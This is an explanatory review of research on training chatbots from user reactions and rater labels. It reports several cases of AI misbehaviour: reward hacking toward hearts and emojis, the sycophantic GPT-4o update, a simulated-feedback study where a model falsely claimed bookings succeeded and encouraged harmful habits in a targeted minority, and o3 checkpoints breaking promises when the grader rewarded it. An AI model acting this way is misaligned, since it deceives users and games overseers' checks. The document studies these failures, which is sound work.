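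Rewarding models for receiving praise proved risky. In both Chatbot Arena and WildChat, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. On Chatbot Arena, many of these requests came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were the best written and most specific, so praise can mean different things on different sites.

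For their main test, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about. One version used only the user's original message, and the other also used the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set. MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions that researchers wrote, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. GPT-4 scored both tests, and higher is better. These are the results for training on WildChat:

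| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random conversations, no feedback used | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Conversations with a complaint, complaint not used | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Conversations with a complaint, complaint used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions but hurt on the realistic ones, where Vicuna ended up worse than it started. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the person wants, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following instructions.

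That is plausible, because this training pairs a user's first message with an answer to something they asked for only later. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, the original request is paired with a vegan recipe. A model trained on that pair learns to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tried to filter out such cases by having an AI model judge whether each complaint in a collection of real conversations would apply to anyone who asked the same question. It judged that only 47.9% would. A rater who reads just the first message couldn't anticipate the other complaints, because that message doesn't contain the information needed.

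They also argue that earlier work underestimated the value of feedback because AI judges can't detect the improvement. They had two models revise 1,000 answers that users had complained about, with and without access to the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. They then asked a stronger AI judge to compare the two revisions in cases where only the one made with the complaint had solved the problem. The judge chose that revision only 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

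These figures from real conversations are not very reliable. A model given a complaint will naturally address it more often, and the judge compared the revisions using only the user's request. Human checkers also agreed only weakly with the program that decided whether a revision had solved the problem (kappa = 0.24).

A second experiment with planted errors is more convincing, because the researchers knew what was wrong. In one example, they changed a database command so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. Checkers agreed well with the program (kappa = 0.81). Gemini fixed 96% of the errors when told how to fix them and 86% when told nothing. Yet when only the informed revision fixed the error, the judge picked that revision 55% of the time.

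In a smaller test, telling the models only that something was wrong, as a thumbs-down does, raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 90% for Gemini and from 49% to 60% for Qwen. So even a bare complaint contains useful information. Liu and colleagues also relied on AI judges, so they may have undervalued answers that used the complaints. But better judging wouldn't solve the vegan pasta problem.

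AI judges can also be wrong about what attracts people. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. When they asked AI models to write answers that would be more popular, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Real users voted more for emotional and memorable answers.

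This result applies only indirectly to chatbots, because the voters were mostly reading answers to other people's questions, perhaps for entertainment. Someone who wants to fix a spreadsheet may well prefer the step-by-step version. The result is a reason not to use an AI model to predict engagement, and not to treat engagement as a measure of help.

### Conversations that could lead users astray

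The largest study of users' reactions to possibly harmful answers comes mainly from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. They call this disempowerment, and distinguish three kinds of distortion:

- Reality distortion affects what a person believes, as when the chatbot confirms that ordinary computer glitches prove someone is spying on them.
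- Value judgment distortion affects what a person considers right or wrong, as when the chatbot declares a partner "toxic" and the user adopts the verdict.
- Action distortion affects what a person does, as when the chatbot writes a breakup message and the user sends it unchanged.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for a conversation to have one of these effects. An AI model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers worked from summaries of groups of conversations to protect users' privacy.

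They applied this to 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Reality distortion potential most often came from flattery, in which the chatbot emphatically agreed with what the user already suspected, rather than from invention.

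Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use. A developer who tested mainly on coding questions would hardly ever see it.

Sometimes a transcript showed that the harm had probably happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or spent money because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted on the chatbot's advice in a way that didn't reflect their own values. Some who had sent messages written by the chatbot said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear cases of distorted value judgments in this sample. These rates are probably too low, because many people who regret something never come back to tell the chatbot.

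The rates depend on how accurately the AI model classified conversations. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. The screening step also missed a little over 10% of the conversations it should have kept.

### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

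Sharma and colleagues then applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The pattern was similar across subjects.

Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values or taken on judgments that weren't theirs. The researchers' explanation is that people often don't notice when they have come to believe something false, whereas the signs of the other two harms often include regret.

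Some of this contrast follows from how the study identified harm. A user who writes "you've opened my eyes" is expressing both a new belief and approval of the chatbot, while one who writes "I should have listened to my own intuition" is already complaining, so the first would be expected to give better ratings. Still, the result shows a serious weakness of thumbs ratings as a safety check, because users can only report harm they have noticed by the time they click.

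The higher ratings for risky conversations don't prove that users prefer risky answers. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so a user may have clicked thumbs-up for twenty helpful replies rather than for the one that confirmed a conspiracy. As with the warmer chatbot, the measure is a share of clicks, and people in emotional conversations may be more inclined to click when they are pleased. But the ratings weren't lower than average, as they should have been if these answers had put many users off.

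Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, roughly when new Claude models were released. Selection may also explain part of this increase. If the new models made fewer plain mistakes, fewer people would click thumbs-down over a broken program, and personal conversations would make up a larger share of the rated ones. Sharma and colleagues say they can't determine the cause. Finding out whether such conversations do lasting harm would require trials that randomly assign people to different chatbots.

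### A reward model on the same kind of choice

Training on these thumbs ratings might teach a chatbot to give riskier answers. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a standard reward model, which they had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, would have the same effect.

Researchers had an AI model write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a risky answer, such as by asking the chatbot to confirm a suspicion. They kept the 360 that most reliably drew such answers from a model instructed to be as validating as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 responses to each, and another model judged which of them supported the distortion.

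The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Larger values of N select more strongly for whatever the reward model favors. The share of risky answers among the selected responses barely changed as N rose from 1 to 32, whereas it would have grown if the reward model favored them. For comparison, the researchers simulated one reward model that always avoided risky answers and another that always chose them.

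The reward model neither favored nor discouraged these answers, whereas users rated conversations that contained them more positively. One possible reason is that the reward model was trained partly for honesty and harmlessness, while users clicking a thumb have no such instructions. If so, the guidelines would be helping here, though not enough to steer the chatbot away from risky answers. The comparison is loose, however, because users rated whole, real conversations, while the reward model scored single responses to artificial prompts chosen to cause trouble.

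The model that judged the responses was also noisy. It sometimes gave different verdicts on responses with no apparent difference, which could hide a real preference in the reward model. At other times it gave different verdicts on two responses with the same advice because only one added something like "you know best".

Some of its labels are debatable too. In one published example, a parent asks what to do about a three-year-old who is screaming because the television is off. Both responses say to keep it off. The one labeled disempowering gives firm instructions, while the other adds that the parent knows the child best and asks how things are going. The reward model scored the firm response higher, 1.25 to 0.56, and a parent dealing with a tantrum might reasonably prefer it too.

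## Live experiments in training on raters' labels and users' reactions

Instead of relying on logs, a company that runs a chatbot can train one version on users' reactions and another without them, then compare the two in an A/B test. Few companies have published such tests, but two teams at Meta have. OpenAI has also explained how it released a bad update to ChatGPT after users in such a test had liked it.

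### A heart on one reply in a thousand

Han and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from user feedback (RLUF), adds users' reactions to the usual training on raters' labels. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold on a reply to attach a heart, and about 0.1% of replies get one. Hearts were most common in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

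Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. They compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active in their second week, adjusting for how much each person had used the chatbot that first day. Users whose share of replies given hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference for thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds.

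These are small effects. If, hypothetically, 30% of users normally return, 8% higher odds would raise that to 31.6%. Ten percentage points is also a huge difference for a reaction that one reply in a thousand receives. And the link is only a correlation. People who already like AI may give more hearts and be more likely to return, whatever the chatbot replies.

The researchers then trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of which had hearts, to estimate the probability $p$ that a reply would get a heart. The training penalty was $-\log p$ for a reply with a heart and $-\log(1-p)$ for a reply without one. Raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt, but these data contain single replies to different people, so it is hard to tell whether a user liked the reply or the whole conversation. On new data, the reward model scored a reply with a heart above one without 85%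 of the time. Some of that accuracy would come from recognizing friendly goodbyes. The model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

The reward model did much better at comparing whole chatbots. Han and colleagues took ten models that Meta had already tested on users, and averaged the reward model's scores for each model's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's A/B tests. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.8, but even then a developer could use the scores to reject a model that would earn fewer hearts, without first showing it to users. As with outsiders' ratings, averages over many conversations are far more reliable than judgments of single ones.

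### Training for hearts

For the live test, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the heart score had. The reward models for helpfulness and safety, both built on paid raters' labels, each had the same weight in all three versions. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
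|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate among users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At these rates, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts for the version without the heart score, 1,100 for the middle version and 1,280 for the last. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 19% for the smaller gain and 19% to 37% for the larger. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but some users may put a heart on nearly everything.

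Han and colleagues report a loss of helpfulness of 4% in the middle version and 16% in the last. These percentages mean little, because only the differences between scores matter. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the last version's drop of 0.25 points means that the helpfulness reward model would prefer the original version's reply to the last version's about 56% of the time. It would prefer the original's reply to the middle version's 52% of the time. So users' heart reactions and the model of raters' choices moved in opposite directions, though not by much. No rater judged these replies directly, and Han and colleagues think part of the loss arose because training for one goal leaves less room to improve on the others.

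The most visible change was in tone, with more cheerful replies and more exclamation marks, though the length of replies hardly changed. The two versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user said hello, the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another conversation, the user typed gibberish and the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye every time. "Bye! Sending Love!" was a typical closing.

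In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, because people tend to react at the end of a pleasant chat. The reward model learned this correlation, and the chatbot then said goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what it was supposed to measure.

But the goodbyes can't explain much of the 28% gain. If an extra 2% of replies contain "bye" and each gets twice the usual number of hearts, the overall rate rises by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where warmth may be a large part of what people want.

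Meta trained the model to earn hearts and also judged it by hearts, so the test can't show whether people were more satisfied in any other way. To deal with the goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness. A rater could easily see that a goodbye is the wrong reply to "hello", so raters' labels may be more useful here for limiting which replies are rewarded for users' reactions than as a competing measure of what users like.

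### Raters' labels as the main reward

The other team at Meta relied mainly on raters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement, and raters ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. In Coyne's terms, these raters supplied evidence about what would hold users' attention, and their own views about what was good for users were irrelevant.

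Nie and colleagues measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days (or other units of time) in the test period on which a person used the characters. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used them at all. Depth can rise simply because light users leave, so a developer needs to look at both measures. For example, if three people send 10, 20 and 60 messages, the average is 30, but it rises to 40 if the first person leaves.

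After the public launch in July 2024, Meta released eight more versions and ran a seven-day A/B test of each. Seven of the eight raised both breadth and depth. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%.

These results suggest that people paid to judge what is engaging can help make a product that users spend more time with. However, the tests compared whole versions, and much else changed between them. For example, letting users ask a character for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%, and changing the training algorithm raised it by 1.5%. No test compared a model trained on raters' labels with one trained without them. Some of the extra use in a week-long test could also be curiosity about a character that has started to behave differently.

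One experiment did isolate the effect of the prompts. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on those from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This supports Brunswik's point that researchers should sample situations as well as people, since even prompts from the same product's users became less useful as the product changed.

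Engagement improved, but mathematical ability suffered. Version 7, the last one before the launch, scored 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for a standard Llama model of the same size. This may not have mattered much to users, since few people ask a fictional character for help with mathematics. The models became much better at staying in character between versions 2 and 8, with the share of replies that broke the character's instructions, as judged by an AI model, falling from 26.6% to 5.8%.

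### The version that scored too well

Version 12 was the exception among the eight. It left breadth almost unchanged, at +0.05%, and reduced depth by 2.9%.

Before release, Nie and colleagues compared each new version with the previous one using two reward models, one trained on users' conversations and the other on conversations with people working for Meta. Both seem to have learned from raters' choices, so they differed mainly in where the conversations came from. The model trained on users' conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while the other did so only 43.7% of the time.

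Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the user-traffic reward model. Any reward model is reliable only for replies fairly similar to the ones raters judged. If raters liked replies with one or two emojis, the model may score replies with ten even higher, although no rater approved of ten. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team changed the guidelines and training data to bring it back down.

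The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. The exact limit is based on a single failure, and a model that really is much better could exceed it. Watching for disagreement between the two reward models is sounder, because a reply that scores well because of one model's errors is less likely to score well with the other. This check wouldn't catch errors that the two models share, which are likely if raters for both sets of conversations followed the same guidelines.

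### Four biases in users' reactions

Nie and colleagues also built reward models that predicted users' reactions, including hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the person carried on within ten minutes. In a small study, their models of thumbs-ups and of carrying on mostly agreed with the raters' reward model about which versions were better. Even so, the team decided against training directly on them because of four biases:

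- Users often ignore a clarifying question and click thumbs-up on the answer that follows. A model of thumbs-ups therefore favors a long answer over the question that made it possible.
- Users tend to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. This rewards flattery and farewells, as Han and colleagues found with hearts.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and making pictures. A reward model can predict reactions well just by recognizing the kind of conversation, without learning what makes a reply good.
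- Users' mood in earlier messages affects how they react to the latest reply. A reward model may learn to read that mood and pay little attention to the reply itself.

A signal with these biases may be good enough for choosing between finished models in an A/B test, because both models get a similar mix of conversations. The biases do much more damage in training, where the model can change its replies to exploit them. For example, it can answer before the question is clear, or end the conversation early.

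Nie and colleagues still found a use for two of the signals, predicted thumbs-ups and the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation. They had models write several replies to a prompt, then chose which replies to train on mainly by raters' preferences, with some weight given to these two signals. This limits the damage a user signal can do, because it can only influence the choice among replies a model has already written.

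The results of RLUF and CharacterFlywheel on training with users' reactions may look contradictory because the teams measured success differently. Han and colleagues counted hearts, and training for hearts did increase them. Nie and colleagues measured use over a week, which a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye is unlikely to increase.

### Raters who read and raters who chat

CharacterFlywheel also compares labels from raters outside a conversation with labels from raters taking part in one. For static labels, raters read an existing conversation and judged possible final replies. For interactive labels, they talked to a character themselves and judged its replies as they went.

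| Accuracy of reward models in predicting raters' choices | Static labels | Interactive labels |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reward model, all labels through December 2024 | 75% | 65% |
| Earlier reward models, on labels collected after their training | 56–62% | 50–55% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the earlier reward models could hardly predict new interactive choices. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the changing nature of live conversation. The result is also consistent with participants having hopes for the conversation that never appear in the text. But the two kinds of label came from different conversations, and the replies in the live chats may have been closer in quality. Meta could have distinguished between these explanations by having other raters read the live chats and judge the same pairs.

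Another of the team's experiments shows that noisy labels can hide a reward model's progress. Three raters judged each pair of replies. When the researchers tested the model against one randomly chosen rater's label for each pair, its accuracy stayed at around 59% to 60% during training. On the pairs where all three raters agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. A developer with only one label per pair could have abandoned a training method that worked.

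None of these results show that the characters were good for users. A lonely person's three-hour conversation with one counts as a success in the depth figure whether it helps them or keeps them from calling a friend. The agreement between raters and users is also easy to overinterpret, because the raters judged what was engaging and the users' behavior measured engagement too.

### The GPT-4o update

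On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, encouraged impulsive actions and fed their anger and doubts. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

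OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, changes to how ChatGPT remembers users, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

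Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings plausibly makes a chatbot sycophantic, but this case, though often cited as proof, doesn't establish that because several things changed at once. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. It did not say what the main reward signal consisted of, so the case is not evidence that raters' labels had been the safeguard. Earlier experiments found that raters sometimes prefer sycophantic answers too.

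The failure of the pre-launch checks is more informative. OpenAI's tests without users generally looked good, but none of the required launch tests measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use in such tests. According to four employees cited in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, people were more likely to come back daily to this version, known inside the company as HH.

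The only warning came from a small group of expert testers, who talk to each new model to see how it behaves. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers found the model "slightly off" and worried about its tone, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in that testing. The Decoder, summarizing an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone did find it too sycophantic and warned against the release. In both accounts, OpenAI's leaders went with the users' reactions, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

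These testers resemble raters more than users, because they judge the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behavior. They were right to be uneasy in this case, but people discuss this update because its launch went wrong. Deciding how much weight such unease deserves also requires knowing how often testers were uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

The A/B test may have been accurate about what it measured. People can prefer each flattering reply when they see it and still come to dislike a chatbot that praises everything. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, fits this explanation. In it, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

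Averages can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose (with invented figures) that an update makes 95% of users 2% more likely to return the next day and the other 5% of users 20% less likely. If both groups were equally likely to return before, the overall return rate would rise by 0.9%, and the A/B test would favor the update. The update would look even better if the harm made those 5% return more often, as a growing delusion might.

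OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with personality and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good. It also planned to add an earlier test with volunteers and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The first promise would have made the most difference in April, because the company already knew about the testers' doubts and lacked only a rule that let them outweigh good test results.

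### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

After the rollback, ChatGPT's users kept using the earlier version of GPT-4o, which still had a reputation for trying to please. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as the default in August 2025, many users protested. VentureBeat reports that users organized under the hashtag #Keep4o, praising the model's conversational tone and emotional responsiveness. Others had built their work around GPT-4o. OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers.

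OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, and one woman told the BBC that she was in tears over losing her AI husband, Barry, according to Small (2026). Other users tried to build their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By then OpenAI faced several wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o.

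The Decoder reported in *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates how many people liked the model, because only paying subscribers had regained access and they had to select it. It can also represent many people, since 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025 is half a million.

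Users objected in April to a chatbot that flattered them, and in August to losing one that many had found warm. These reactions are consistent if they came from different people, or if users wanted warmth without false praise. Either way, OpenAI could not have satisfied everyone with a single default, and averaging users' reactions would have hidden both groups.

These users clearly wanted the tool, as did the programmers who turned down paid work rather than give up AI, but that doesn't show it was good for them. Someone can be devastated to lose a companion whether it helped them through a bad year or displaced their other relationships.

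### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could do in the worst case. They simulated the users with language models, because repeatedly releasing harmful models to real users to collect feedback would have been expensive and unethical.

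The chatbot was a small Llama model that had already been through safety training. It talked to simulated users, received simulated thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, and learned from the replies with especially good or bad feedback. The researchers repeated this cycle several times. In one setting, users asked for help booking a flight, the booking system returned an error, and users tended to react badly when told about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage it.

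The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting reward such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave everyone else normal advice. In the main version, the descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to spot, but the result also held without those hints. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model, since general tests are unlikely to include the rare cues that trigger the bad behavior.

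Safety measures helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training made the chatbot score better on standard tests but barely reduced the harmful advice. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another AI model stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

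Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to manipulate in this way. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters have in common. But a user's messages may reveal loneliness or a craving for approval, and a chatbot with memory can collect more such information over time. Raters who hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's once did, are an exception, because their messages also reveal something about them.

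Raters have this advantage because they aren't part of the conversation, not because of their expertise. In other respects, being outside the conversation is a weakness.

The experiment used models that are now very old, and the researchers set up the simulated users to reward harmful replies. It therefore can't show how common such users are, or whether a company's full training process would have the same effect. But it shows that a chatbot can learn to treat a small group badly while the average feedback improves, and companies' usual A/B tests would be unlikely to detect this.

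### Models that side with the grader

In all these cases, developers worried about whether to train on raters' labels or users' reactions. Another concern is that a model might learn to aim for high scores rather than to help users. Ordinary testing can't distinguish it from a model that aims to help, because the two behave identically whenever helpful answers get the best scores.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. An automated grader scored the model's answers.

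They changed what the model believed by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of the model read that the grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred the opposite. A second copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that didn't mention anyone's preferences, and calculated

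$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want the opposite}) - \text{rate}(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where the rate is how often the copy's programs have the feature $f$, such as double quotation marks. If the feature appears in 70% of the programs when the grader wants it and in 30% when users do (invented figures), the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. Setting the two against each other matters because a model that only read about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it.

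The researchers did this at four stages of training, also comparing the grader with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 kinds of programming task, the gap in the grader's favor grew as training went on. The gaps between users, leadership and the law changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anything it read. The growth in the grader's advantage was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

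The same thing happened with honesty, not only with something as harmless as quotation marks. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. This time the documents described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

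| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A developer who tested the late version while it believed the grader valued honesty would have found it far more honest than the early version, but the same model broke its promise nearly every time when it believed it would lose the reward by being honest.

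This evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, though Højmark and colleagues checked several such possibilities and found that none explained the growth. Because the versions they tested had no safety training, the results don't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave.

The grader in this study scored programs automatically, so the results may not carry over to paid raters. If they do, training on raters' labels could produce a model that satisfies raters in tests but serves users less well when the context suggests no rater is watching. Researchers could test this with the same method, using documents that describe paid raters preferring one kind of answer and users another.

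## Trials that follow users' wellbeing over days and months

Some trials test whether chatbots leave people better off, which the A/B test of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update couldn't show. Researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to none, and later measure outcomes such as loneliness, mood and satisfaction with friends. Several such trials appeared in 2025 and 2026, and in most of them people's approval of a chatbot was a poor predictor of how they felt weeks later.

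### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how flattering advice affects people who have quarreled with someone. In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict from Reddit and imagined being the poster, whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. The participants then saw an AI reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the Reddit readers. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model either to approve of what the person had done or to condemn it. All participants answered questions immediately afterwards, mostly on seven-point scales.

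| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's responses | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |

People in the first experiment were in much the same position as paid raters, since they read a reply to somebody else's problem. Those in the second were closer to users. Both groups preferred the flattering AI by the same margin, so a developer who compared raters with users would have found that they closely agreed in preferring the worse adviser. Real raters might have done better if their guidelines had told them to value honesty.

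Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in the *Science* version, and again found that a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility. The experiments don't show that flattery alone made people less willing to apologize. In the live conversations, the other AI treated participants' behavior as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the gap may come from that AI making people more willing to apologize. Nobody heard the other side of these quarrels, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The researchers also measured intentions within minutes, not what people did the following week.

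Some of the same researchers then ran a longer trial with a fairer comparison (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where the person was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do harm.

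After each conversation, people with the flattering AI felt more understood and in a better mood than people with the neutral one, and they found the conversation more helpful. But over the three weeks they reported being slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Researchers usually express such differences as Cohen's d:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of one group} - \text{average of the other}}{\text{standard deviation within the groups}}$$

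The effect size here was d = 0.20, which means a randomly chosen person with the flattering AI has about a 44% chance of being more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group. If there were no effect, the chance would be 50%.

This is a small effect on one of many measures, and the researchers listed it in advance as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. The flattering AI didn't reduce the time people spent with others, and it made no clear difference to their general mood, intellectual humility or how well they felt other people understood them. In another experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering AI did not make participants blame the other party more than a conversation with the neutral AI did. This result strengthens the suspicion that Cheng and colleagues' harsh comparison exaggerated the effect of flattery.

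*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter trial at Google DeepMind that also looked at people's relationships with each other. In the trial, 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice every day for five days. One version of the AI had access to earlier conversations, another had the person's answers to a long survey, and a third had no personal information. Over the five days, people came to find all three versions more useful and feel closer to them, and personal information made no clear difference to either change.

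People with the first and third versions became less comfortable asking other humans for advice, but those whose AI had the survey answers did not. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that an AI working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. The trial had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show that talking to a chatbot caused the decline. It also didn't measure wellbeing.

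### Wanting and liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a stronger pull toward the slot machines every month while enjoying them less. With chatbots, a thumbs-up is closer to liking and a return visit is closer to wanting. If users keep returning to a chatbot they enjoy less, a developer who relies on return visits could mistake habit for satisfaction.

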